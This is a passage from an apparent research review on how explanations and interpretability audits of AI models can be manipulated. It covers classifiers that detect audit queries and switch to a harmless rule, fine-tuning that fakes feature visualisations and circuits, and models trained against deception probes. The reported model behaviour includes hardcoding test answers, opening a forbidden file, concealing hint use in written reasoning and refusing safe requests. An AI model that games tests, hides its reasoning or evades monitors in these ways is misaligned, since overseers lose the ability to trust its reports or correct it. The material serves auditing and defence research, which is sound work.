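|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The LIME results are the stronger evidence, because the classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decision as f every time. Race or gender also appeared in second or third place only about as often as columns that played no part. In the SHAP attack on the communities data, which looks just as successful, the classifier's decisions differed from f's in a quarter of cases. It had probably misclassified some real records as artificial and applied the harmless rule to them. To that extent its behaviour had changed, and the new explanation was partly true.

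The attack worked less well against SHAP when the harmless rule combined two invented columns, removing race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. SHAP's shares must add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. According to Slack and colleagues, this requirement spreads importance over several columns when no single one explains the prediction.

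The attack also depends on recognising artificial records reliably. On COMPAS, the detector that separated real from artificial records needed an F1 score of about 0.8 before the attack badly fooled LIME. SHAP began to give misleading results at about 0.45, but hiding race from it completely required a very accurate detector. Adjusting the tools' settings did not help the auditor, but switching tools did. Classifiers designed to fool LIME failed against SHAP, and those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

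### Slopes that the data do not fix

Other tools explain a decision by its gradient, which is how steeply the model's output changes when each input changes slightly. They are common for images, where the explanation is a map of the pixels that matter most. These tools do not need artificial records, but an attacker can manipulate them too.

Two attacks appeared in 2019. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues changed the input but not the model, the kind of attack that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines. Barely visible changes to an image turned its map of important pixels into a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". Dombrowski and colleagues used the geometry of the network's function to derive an upper limit on how far such changes can move an explanation, and used that limit to design more robust explanations.

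Heo, Joo and Moon left the images unchanged and trained networks whose explanations pointed to different pixels, with only a slight loss of accuracy. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explained why this works and proved that a stronger version is possible.

Their argument is easiest to follow with two inputs. Suppose a model scores applicants by income x alone, so that its score is s = x. The bank also records the tax t that each applicant pays, which is always 40% of income. The bank now changes the model to

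s′ = x + 10 · (0.4x − t) = 5x − 10t

For every real applicant, the term in brackets is zero, so the score and the decision are unchanged. But the gradient, which was 1 for income and 0 for tax, is now 5 for income and −10 for tax. On a graph of tax against income, all real applicants lie on a single line. The data determine how the score changes along that line, but the bank can freely choose how it changes for someone who pays more or less than 40% in tax.

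Anders and colleagues used this trick to hide discrimination. Their loan model gave gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. After they added the tax column and multiplied the bracketed term by 1,000, the gradient was 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Gender now looks irrelevant, although the model makes the same decisions as before.

The two large numbers cancel for every real applicant, like the paired inputs of +10 and −10 in the attribution graph example. The disguise depends on tax being exactly 40% of income. If an applicant's tax differed from that by 0.01 on the model's scale, the score would shift by 10, far more than the 1.8 that separates men from women. Real tax systems have bands and deductions, so a bank would do better with a column that repeats another exactly, such as income in a second currency. It could also use a smaller multiplier, since 3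 is enough to give both income and tax steeper slopes than gender.

The general theorem extends this reasoning to curved data. The data manifold is the set of inputs that can really occur. If it has d dimensions and each input has D numbers, the data leave about D − d directions free. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier and any target explanation, another classifier exists with the same output everywhere on the manifold and an explanation close to the target. Its mean squared error from the target is at most d/D, with explanations scaled so that every number lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If real images varied in only 1,000 independent ways, the error would be below 0.007.

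The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to build it. For neural networks, Anders and colleagues trained a copy of the original model both to keep the same outputs and to match the target explanation. Azzolin and colleagues' attack on graph neural networks works similarly.

### The projection defence

A possible remedy, based on the same geometry, is to ignore slopes in directions that real data never take. In the two-input example, an applicant who earns 1 more always pays 0.4 more tax. The original score then rises by 1, and the altered score rises by 5 − 10 × 0.4, which is also 1. An explanation that reports only this change is therefore identical for the two models, whatever multiplier the bank uses. In the three-column example, the same calculation gives a slope of 0.9 for gender and 400.1 − 400 = 0.1 for income and tax together, so the discrimination is visible again.

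Anders and colleagues call this projecting the explanation onto the manifold, and report that it makes explanations much harder to manipulate. The auditor has to know the directions in which the data can vary. These are simple to work out for a fixed tax rate, but the auditor has to estimate them for images, and an error would give the manipulator back some freedom.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite Anders and colleagues for the claim that no method of explaining a finished model can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. But Anders and colleagues' theorem covers only ordinary gradients and two closely related methods, and the projection defence comes from the same paper. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that data cannot establish whether a model's reasoning is fair without assumptions about what causes what. This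 limit applies to correlated columns. If everyone in one neighbourhood belonged to one ethnic group and everyone elsewhere to another, a model that used ethnicity and a model that used neighbourhood would make identical decisions. Projection would give the two columns equal shares in both cases.

### Scoring explanations on real records only

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, January 2026) tested a different remedy against the attack on LIME and SHAP. Its method, AXE, scores existing explanations using only real records.

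Suppose an explanation ranks race as the most important column for a defendant. AXE hides the other columns, finds the real defendants most similar in race, and guesses that the model made the same decision about this defendant as it did about most of them. It repeats this for every defendant, using the column ranked highest in each one's explanation. The score is the share of correct guesses. The guesses will be good if race drives the model's decisions and poor if the top-ranked column is a decoy. The model's decisions about artificial records don't affect the score.

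Rawal and colleagues built ten classifiers like those of Slack and colleagues, on the same three data sets. For each one, they compared an explanation that named the column the classifier used with explanations that named a decoy. AXE scored the true explanation higher all ten times, with scores between 0.96 and 1 for the true explanations and between 0.68 and 0.77 for the decoys. Two older measures, which change the supposedly important or unimportant columns and track the model's output, failed on three and seven of the ten classifiers, respectively. Like LIME and SHAP, they query the model on artificial records, so the disguise works on them too.

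This is a strong result against the attack as Slack and colleagues designed it. But every classifier relied on a single column, Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, and no attacker tried to beat AXE itself. An attacker could do so by choosing a decoy that closely tracks the protected column. In the segregated town, an explanation that named the neighbourhood would score as well as one that named ethnicity, because both columns predict the decisions equally well. The decoys in the test were much less informative. Two of the three data sets used invented columns that had no correlation with race.

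AXE also assumes that the model behaves the same way in an audit as it does in use. A company that answers queries over the internet could give auditors different answers from the ones its customers get. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) discusses two analyses in which the auditor knows the type of model behind the answers, such as a neural network with ten layers. According to both, a sufficiently flexible model can always be manipulated without the auditor detecting it. An auditor needs evidence that the company does not control, such as a record of the decisions customers received.

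### Choosing the data for the audit

A company can also mislead an auditor without altering the model or the tool if it chooses the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies audits in which the company submits a sample of its records. The auditor calculates the disparate impact, which is the less favoured group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other group's rate. Regulators often require at least 0.8. A supervisory authority with access to all the records can test whether the sample is representative.

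The researchers acted as a dishonest company. Some of their methods gave certain records more weight in the sample, while others altered records or replaced them with similar ones. They then looked for the fairest-looking sample that passed all seven statistical tests of representativeness. The table shows the highest disparate impact they reached with samples of 10% and 20% of the records.

| Data set | True value | 10% sample | 20% sample |
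|---|---|---|---|
| Income (1994 census) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income (newer data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The company could reach 0.8 undetected on only three of the seven data sets. On two of these, the true value was already close to the limit. The third was bank fraud, where only about 1% of cases are positive, so changing a few records shifts the ratio a lot.

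Larger samples helped the authority in every case. A small honest sample can differ a lot from the full data by chance, so the tests have to tolerate large differences, which can let manipulated samples pass too. Combining tests also helped, because samples designed to pass one test often failed another. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors don't let the company choose the sample freely, and that they keep the right to see the full data or request more.

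### Choosing which true explanation to give

An explanation can mislead even if every word is true. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, and most decisions have many of them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman refused a loan. The lender tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is correct, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender has said that it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the explanation about her sex.

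Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if a better one was available under the rule the provider actually committed to. An auditor sees only the rule the provider states, and the provider can choose that rule afterwards. In one of their examples, a lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender switches from counting the changes to measuring their total size. Both rules are standard, and the lender's preferred explanation ranks first under the second one.

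One test of detection used census data and a common tool for generating counterfactuals. The simulated provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the provider's full code and checked the first ten explanations found nothing wrong. Among the first 100, eight broke the stated rule. If the auditor does not know the random settings that the provider used, even a large sample may not show whether the provider followed its rule. In 25 of 100 paired runs, avoiding the sensitive columns produced explanations with fewer changes on average than not avoiding them. This can happen because the tool stops at the first answer it finds, so chance can affect the number of changes more than deliberate selection does.

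Hinns and colleagues conclude that auditors should rely less on detecting cherry-picking afterwards and more on setting the procedure in advance. A provider that had to register its tool, settings and selection rule before seeing any explanations would have far fewer explanations to choose from.

### Which steps of graph extraction are exposed

A model's owner can steer an explanation tool if it reads the model at points that the model's deployed behaviour does not constrain. The attacks on LIME and SHAP exploit their use of artificial records, and the attacks on gradients exploit slopes in directions that real data never take. In both cases the owner can change what the tool finds without changing any real decision. Fairwashed surrogates, selected samples and cherry-picked counterfactuals need no change to the model, because many of each are compatible with the same behaviour and the owner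 chooses which to present.

None of these experiments involved an attribution graph. Researchers have attacked circuits directly by fine-tuning language models. The table applies the condition to the main steps of the extraction method itself, and its entries are inferences from how the method works.

| Step | What the step reads | Does deployed behaviour fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations on a real prompt | The model's internal state | Partly, since different internal states can lead to the same output |
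| Training the transcoder | The outputs of the MLP layers on training texts | No, since many transcoders can match these outputs |
| Calculating edges | Slopes of the replacement model with attention frozen | No |
| Ablation | The model with some parts switched off | No, since this state does not occur in normal use |
| Labelling features | The texts that activate a feature | Only for the texts that the labeller sees |

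Recording activations is the safest of these steps if the auditor chooses realistic prompts. A model's owner can change the internal state without changing the output, but the model still computes its answer through that state, so a graph that shows the change may be accurate. The exception is activity with no net effect, such as a cancelling pair.

The graph's edges are more vulnerable to fairwashing. An edge's weight has the form of an input multiplied by its gradient, as does one of the explanations that Anders and colleagues' theorem covers. Transcoder training leaves many of these gradients undetermined, which is how the false feature in Olah's toy model could arise.

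As with split causes, a developer has more control over the slopes if it supplies both the model and the transcoder. If the auditor trains the transcoder, the developer can influence the slopes only indirectly, through the model's activations, and the sparsity penalty adds to the training loss when the transcoder represents a cancelling pair as two active features.

Ablation resembles LIME's queries because it puts the model into a state that ordinary inputs would not produce. GPT-2 small's backup heads already behave differently in that state, although nobody trained them to deceive. A model could in principle detect that a component is missing and switch to a harmless mechanism, as Slack and colleagues' classifiers do when they detect artificial records. Replacing a component's activation with one from another real text, instead of setting it to zero, makes the intervention harder to detect.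 Detection may still be possible, because the resulting combination of activations may never occur on ordinary inputs.

The closest parallel for labels is the manipulated audit sample. A feature that responds to both tax terms and ethnic surnames would look harmless if the labeller saw only financial documents. The labeller needs texts the developer did not select, and enough of them to include the rarer cases.

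## Fine-tuning that changes feature pictures and circuits

To interpret a graph, a reader has to know what its nodes respond to. If a graph traces a loan refusal to feature 1,207, for example, the reader needs to know whether that feature responds to missed payments or to foreign surnames. Researchers have fine-tuned image-recognition networks to change the pictures used to label features, and later to change the circuits too.

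### Labels from extreme examples

The usual way to label a unit is to look for the inputs that excite it most. If f(x) is the unit's activation on an input x, the researcher looks for

x* = the input x in the set X that makes f(x) largest

Feature visualisation finds images that strongly activate a unit in a network. One method selects the few photographs in a collection that activate the unit most. The other starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, which produces a synthetic image. In networks that slide small filters across an image, the unit is usually a channel, meaning all the responses of one filter.

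Labels in language models are often based on similar evidence. Arora and colleagues note that people had labelled the nodes of attribution graphs by hand, using, for example, the texts that activate each feature. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a description can predict a feature's activations and still fit unrelated features equally well. It therefore recommends testing each description on new examples and against neighbouring features.

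The inputs that make a unit most and least active reveal little about how it responds to other inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a strong version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. Suppose a researcher knows these extreme inputs and how active the unit is on each. If the unit could belong to any neural network, no method of predicting its response to other inputs is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between the two activations. Real units may be more predictable than this worst case, but a manipulator still has plenty of room to change a unit's extreme examples without changing its other responses, or the reverse.

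### Replacing the top images

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, tested whether a developer could change which images most excite a network's channels without changing its outputs. Most of their experiments used AlexNet, an image classifier with five filter layers. They fine-tuned it to keep its original predictions while responding less to the ten images that had most excited each channel of a layer. In another version, they trained every channel to respond most to photographs of goldfish.

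To see how much the channels themselves had changed, they compared each channel's ranking of a large set of images before and after. Kendall's τ takes every pair of images and calculates

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the ranking is unchanged, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2. The table gives averages over all channels in AlexNet's fifth layer.

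| Training | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without an attack | 0.969 | 98% | 56.5% |
| Removing the top images | 0.530 | 77% | 56.2% |
| Promoting goldfish | 0.654 | 83% | 56.3% |

Nearly all the top images for the channels shown changed, usually to images of different things. One channel had responded most to peacocks, but after the goldfish training, five of its top six images were goldfish. A "goldfish" label would be accurate for the channel's strongest responses, but the channel still ranked about four-fifths of image pairs in the same order as before. The attack worked less well on early layers, which detect simple things, such as edges and colours, that the rest of the network depends on.

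Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues checked whether a channel's old role had moved to another channel, where an auditor could still find it. They found little sign of this, but warn that their measures may be imperfect.

They also tried a form of fairwashing, using about 14,000 photographs of people with gender labels. They trained the units that respond to people so that they would react the same way to men and women. More of these units then had a balanced mix of men and women among their top images, but the classifier remained about as unfair as before. The gap between how often it correctly recognised male and female baseball players went from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points. The new pictures accurately showed what the units responded to, but an auditor who took them as evidence that the classifier was fair would have been wrong.

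The synthetic images hardly changed in any of these attacks. One channel's synthetic image still suggested cats even though most of its top photographs were of goldfish, so an auditor who compared the two would have noticed a problem.

### A separate path for synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues had already done the reverse, changing the synthetic images without changing the response to photographs. They added a small group of units to Inception-V1, another image classifier. One of these units detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, and it was right 99.5% of the time. The group passes on the signal of a feather-detecting unit for photographs and that of a doughnut-detecting unit for synthetic images. A search for the image that most activates the group therefore produces a doughnut, even though the group doesn't respond to doughnuts in photographs.

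Researchers fine-tuned a model to change the feature pictures of every unit in its last layer, which lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP worked in the same way.

An auditor who inspected the network's structure could find the added units. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by changing only existing weights. The fine-tuning altered a feature's response to the artificial images that the search passes through on its way from noise to a picture the attacker chose, and trained the network to preserve its internal activations on real images. The method worked on several kinds of network, including CLIP, a model that links images with text, where it replaced the picture for a feature that responds to assault rifles.

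In small networks, the fake pictures were nearly perfect copies of the target. In ResNet-50, a larger classifier, a picture meant to show a Dalmatian with a tennis ball contained the dog's eyes and fur and the ball's green colour, but not the whole scene. Bareeva and colleagues also describe a simple defence that recovers what the feature really responds to.

Even in a network that nobody has manipulated, synthetic images can take a different path from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that a class's synthetic image and photographs produced in the original Inception-V1. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

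They conclude that feature visualisation is unsuitable for audits by someone who did not train the model, and recommend using it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. They also advise looking at real images alongside the synthetic ones, but note that a developer can manipulate real examples too. *VITAL* (2025) uses the statistics of real images to make synthetic ones easier to recognise. This should also make the synthetic images harder for a network to distinguish from real photographs, although that was not the method's main purpose.

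### An attack on both kinds of picture

Comparing real and synthetic images protects an auditor only if an attacker cannot change both. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) presents ProxPulse, an attack designed to change both. It fine-tunes a network so that the channels in a layer respond very strongly to a few chosen images and to anything close to them. Searches for the real and synthetic images that most activate a channel then tend to end up near the chosen images.

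Nanfack and colleagues tested ProxPulse on AlexNet and three larger classifiers, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each. After the attack, almost all the synthetic images in a layer looked alike, and the top photographs had also changed. The table shows how the attack affected the channels' rankings of real images in three layers.

| Network and layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kendall's τ |
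|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 5 | 56.5% | 56.0% | 0.746 |
| AlexNet, layer 4 | 56.5% | 55.7% | −0.276 |
| ResNet-50, early layer | 80.3% | 79.6% | −0.377 |

Layer 5 provides the best evidence that the pictures were misleading, because its channels kept 87% of image pairs in the same order while their pictures changed completely. In the other two layers, more than 60% of pairs switched order, so those channels had begun to behave differently and their new pictures were partly right. Bareeva and colleagues raise the same concern about ProxPulse, which preserves the network's outputs but does not explicitly preserve its internal activations.

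### From pictures to circuits

Nanfack and colleagues then tested whether the attack also changed circuits. To extract a circuit, they chose one channel, called the head, and scored the connections leading to it from earlier layers. Each connection's score is its weight times the head's gradient with respect to that weight, so it depends on the kind of gradient that Anders and colleagues showed how to manipulate. The highest-scoring connections form the circuit, and the circuit's graph shows each channel as its synthetic image.

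The circuits partly withstood ProxPulse. In the two circuits the researchers show in detail, at least half of the channels in each earlier layer stayed in the graph, though some had new pictures. Connection scores from before and after the attack were strongly correlated across ten randomly chosen circuits in each of two layers. When the researchers pruned all but 30% of the weights, the head's picture also returned to roughly its original form. An auditor could therefore look for this kind of tampering by drawing the picture at several levels of pruning.

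Their next attack, CircuitBreaker, targets the circuit directly. It aims to keep the head's picture and function while lowering the ranks of the connections that originally scored highest. They applied it separately to ten heads in each of AlexNet's last three filter layers, and also tried it on ResNet-50. They checked four things:

- AlexNet's accuracy stayed close to 56.5%.
- The heads' responses to real images stayed similar, provided that the circuit kept more than half of the weights.
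- The connection scores in earlier layers were only weakly correlated with the original ones.
- The heads' pictures changed little, while those of the earlier channels in the graph mostly changed.

One head responds to round objects with a vertical axis. Its original graph contained channels for round outlines and channels for vertical lines, which makes sense. After the attack, the graph contained mostly different channels but still looked plausible, so a reader who had not seen the original would have no reason to doubt it.

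Attacking many circuits at once was harder. When Nanfack and colleagues attacked 30 heads in layer 4 together, accuracy fell to 55.8% and the correlation in earlier layers was about 0.6, higher than in the separate attacks. One of the two circuits they show from this attack had barely changed. In the journal version, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) give the overall result as a fall from near-perfect correlation to about 0.6.

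### What a correlation of 0.6 means

A Kendall's τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs of connections kept their order and 20% switched, so the attack substantially affected the scores that determine the graph. But τ does not measure how much the graph itself changed, because it weights every pair equally and the graph shows only the top-ranked connections.

Suppose a layer has 100 connections and the graph shows the top four. If those four drop to the bottom of the ranking and the other 96 keep their order, the graph shows four different connections, yet τ is still 0.84. If the four stay on top and the other 96 are shuffled randomly, the graph is unchanged, but τ is about 0.08. An auditor therefore also needs to know how many of the originally displayed nodes and edges still appear in the graph. Few still appeared in most of the examples that Nanfack and colleagues drew.

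The new graph may accurately describe the altered network despite a low correlation, because fine-tuning may have moved the computation to other connections. The extracted circuits give this some support, since circuits from attacked networks matched the head's original responses about as well as circuits from the original network did. But they did so reliably only when they included more than half of the weights, and a circuit that large may well contain the old mechanism along with the new one.

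It is still unclear whether CircuitBreaker makes a graph false or gives the network a different mechanism that the graph shows correctly. Switching off the original top connections in the attacked network would help to tell which, but the 2024 experiments did not include this test. If the head stopped working, the new scores would be understating a real cause. If it kept working, the attack had probably moved the mechanism, unless backup connections had taken over. Nanfack and colleagues conclude that circuit-based explanations lack uniqueness and stability, and their results support this.

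A developer might benefit in either case. If a network can do the same job in several ways, the developer could train it to use the one that looks most innocent.

### How much ordinary fine-tuning changes a circuit

Attacks like these stand out only if they change a circuit more than normal training does. The comparison is easy for AlexNet, because fine-tuning without an attack barely changed the channels. But that fine-tuning only trained the network to reproduce its own predictions on familiar images, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models to do something new.

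In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning changes circuits in language models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on five kinds of mathematics problem the models had been bad at, such as continuing a number sequence. At each stage of training, they extracted a circuit containing the most important 5% of edges. These circuits reproduced most of the models' performance before and after training.

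In the three tasks compared in most detail, edges entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of nodes, relative to their starting numbers. The edge changes were concentrated in the middle layers, while the earliest layers hardly changed. The circuit became more stable as training went on. A list of nodes would understate the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, because much of the change is in how the nodes connect.

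Other studies found smaller changes. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) found in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* that further training a model to complete sentences with the right name strengthened its existing mechanism for the task. Training on corrupted data damaged specific parts of the circuit, and retraining on clean data restored the original mechanism. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) found that fine-tuning specialised a circuit that the original Llama model already had.

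Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. GPT-2 already completes nearly all the name sentences correctly, so fine-tuning can improve it only slightly. If they are right, an auditor should expect a circuit to stay stable when a model is trained further on a familiar task, and its connections to change considerably when the task is new.

Méloux et al. and Makou et al. found that repeated extractions can return different circuits even without any fine-tuning. To judge whether a change is suspicious, an auditor would ideally fine-tune a second copy of the original model on similar data without the suspected objective, then extract several circuits from each copy. This requires the original model and suitable training data, which a developer might not hand over.

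### A model that uses hints silently

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tested whether transcoders can detect a change that a model's written reasoning conceals. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, on multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained hints about the answer. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model learned to follow the hints while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

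They then ran the altered model with cross-layer transcoders that Google had trained on the original model. A transcoder can reproduce only the kind of computation it was trained to imitate, so a larger error than usual suggests that fine-tuning has added new computation. The errors suggested that this had happened in layers 20 to 23. Two transcoder features, in layers 12 and 15, were also active on every tested prompt in the altered model and on none in the original.

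This use of transcoders helps an auditor because whoever fine-tunes the model has no control over transcoders that someone else trained earlier. They can therefore serve as a fixed reference, much like the trusted pages in personalised PageRank. If the transcoders are public, however, the developer could still train the model against them.

But the transcoders could not distinguish hint use from harmless changes in answer formatting. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change from fine-tuning. If harmless fine-tuning runs differed from one another by even 10%, that variation would be as large as the signal. An auditor who saw only the total would know that the model had changed, but not that it had learned to hide something.

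The location is also uncertain. A transcoder can fail in layer 20 because that layer computes something new, or because earlier layers now send it unfamiliar activations. Both new features are in earlier layers, which fits the second explanation, but they may have nothing to do with hints. A feature that is active on every prompt could instead reflect the new answer format.

Singhal and Kumar also found a correlation of 0.971 between the changes in transcoder error for correct hints and those for wrong hints. They take this as proof that the model has a general mechanism for concealment, whatever the hint says. A simpler explanation would be that about nine-tenths of the change has nothing to do with hints, which would make the two sets of errors very similar even without such a mechanism. Training a copy of the model to use the same answer format, but without hints, would help separate the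 two explanations.

The model was also easier to inspect than a real one might be. Training on a single narrow task tends to leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, and nobody trained this model to evade transcoders. It learned to leave the hints out of its written reasoning, which is a different kind of explanation from a graph of its features.

### No published attack on a language model's graph

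As of December 2026, no published work appears to show someone deliberately fine-tuning a language model to falsify its attribution graph. The closest work has other aims. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) studies models whose operators scramble the internals to protect users' privacy. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* studies tampering with the tool used to interpret the model.

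CircuitBreaker is the closest demonstration, but it would not carry over directly to attribution graphs. It changed scores calculated from the network's own weights, whereas an attribution graph also depends on a transcoder. An auditor can use a transcoder trained on the original model or train a new one.

If the auditor keeps the old transcoder, any new computation it cannot reproduce should appear as error nodes. An attacker would have to keep those errors within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces, or build the deception from features the transcoder already has. If the auditor trains a new transcoder, the new one can adapt to the altered model, but its features will not match the old ones one for one. The auditor would then have to match old features to new ones before judging whether a cause had disappeared, which would be harder if an attacker had split the cause into small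 pieces.

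## What happens when training or selection rewards a clean explanation

CircuitBreaker aims to change what a graph shows. A developer can produce a similar result unintentionally by rewarding models whose internals look good. Suppose a lender wants a loan model that ignores ethnicity, so it penalises the model during training whenever an interpretability tool detects ethnicity inside it. The model may avoid the penalty either by no longer using ethnicity or by using it in a form that the tool does not recognise.

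Most of the evidence about which change to expect comes from probes, which detect a single concept in a model's activations. Applying this evidence to graphs requires further assumptions.

### Loss, reward and filter

The most direct way to use a probe in training is to add its score to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = task loss + λ · probe score

The constant λ sets how much the probe score counts. Training adjusts each weight according to how it affects the loss. Because the probe score depends on the activations, these adjustments can change the activations specifically to lower the score.

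Suppose a model's output depends on the sum of two internal numbers, u + w, and the probe reads only u. If the unwanted concept moves from u to w, the probe's score drops to zero and the output stays the same. If the concept helps with the task, removing it altogether would lower the score just as much but raise the task loss, so training favours moving it to w.

A developer can instead use the score in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to each task and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely:

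reward = task reward − λ · probe score

Here the score is just a number attached to an answer. Training uses it to make that answer more or less likely, but does not calculate how changing the activations behind the same answer would lower the score. Training therefore mainly pushes the model to change its text. An answer can get a low probe score by being honest, or by being dishonest in words that do not set off the probe. The activations can still shift as a side effect, because every update changes the weights that produce them.

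A developer who uses the probe as a filter trains several candidate models without it, applies it to each finished model, and keeps one that passes. No candidate has adapted to the probe, so passing is better evidence that a model is good than it would be if the models had been trained to pass. But some bad models pass by chance, and if most candidates are bad, the models that pass can include more bad ones than good ones.

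### A deception detector in a coding task

Developers often train models to write programs by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. A model that can see the tests can cheat by hardcoding, which means writing a program that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) introduced a coding environment where models learn to hardcode without any encouragement. Earlier experiments had rewarded models directly for harmful output, which developers would not normally do. The study then penalised answers that set off a deception detector, a probe that checks the model's activations for signs of dishonesty.

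The training had three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the model writes | Why the detector stays quiet | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A real solution | There is nothing to detect | With a strong detector penalty and a strong KL penalty |
| Changed internal representations | A deceptive answer | The activations behind such answers have changed | During reinforcement learning, with or without the detector penalty |
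| Changed text | A deceptive answer, usually with a justification for the hardcoding | The new wording does not set it off | With a detector penalty, if the two penalties were not strong enough |

The KL penalty grows as the model's predictions move away from those it made before this training. It helps because the original model would rarely write a hardcoded solution or a contrived justification for one.

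The representations changed even in a run without any detector penalty, so the change was not a response to the detector. In that run, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also became more likely to describe hardcoding as acceptable, so they may have come to represent it as honest. A new probe trained on the coding task itself still detected hardcoding perfectly, which shows that the information was still in the activations.

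Taufeeque and colleagues also proved that, under standard reinforcement learning methods, a detector penalty cannot directly change the activations behind a given answer. This explains why the penalty encouraged only changes in the text.

The paper concludes that deception detectors are usable as training signals. In the abstract published by ICML, a machine-learning conference, strong enough penalties "reliably yield" honest models, while the abstract on FAR.AI's website has the weaker "can yield". Either way, a developer has to know whether the penalties were strong enough, and the detector cannot show this because it flags nothing in all three cases. In a coding task, the developer can run the program on new test cases, but few other kinds of dishonesty are so easy to check.

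### Training through internal representations

A larger set of experiments gave more encouraging results. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and language models with up to 32 billion parameters against measures of the models' internals, then tested whether probes could still detect the penalised concepts.

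In one experiment, a language model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact number was in a file the model was told not to open. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates. When a probe-based score was subtracted from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, and by the end it solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. Discarding the attempts in which it had opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

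The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, although the models had not trained on chess. The untrained model opened that file in 30% of attempts, and the models trained with the penalty opened it in at most 0.4%.

The aim of another experiment was to stop two models from giving harmful answers. The table shows how well probes detected the penalised behaviour in each experiment. The first row gives balanced accuracy and the second gives AUROC. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both.

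| Behaviour | Original probe before training | Original probe after training through its score | Original probe after using its score only as a reward | New probe after training through the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe failed when training could change the activations through its score, as in the example with u and w. It stayed much more accurate when the score was used only as a reward. In both cases, a new probe recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result for a Llama model trained against harmfulness detectors. On four test sets, the AUROC of a new probe was within 0.02 of its value on the original model.

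Models can behave badly even when the probe stays intact. Fel and colleagues computed one version of the harmfulness reward on a frozen copy of the original model. Training with this version cut the models' harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01, while training through the probe cut it only to 0.16 and 0.19. But the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% after training through the probe. With longer training, they began to write moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still earned a good score. Freezing the copy stops a model from improving its score by changing its activations, but the model can still score well by writing useless text.

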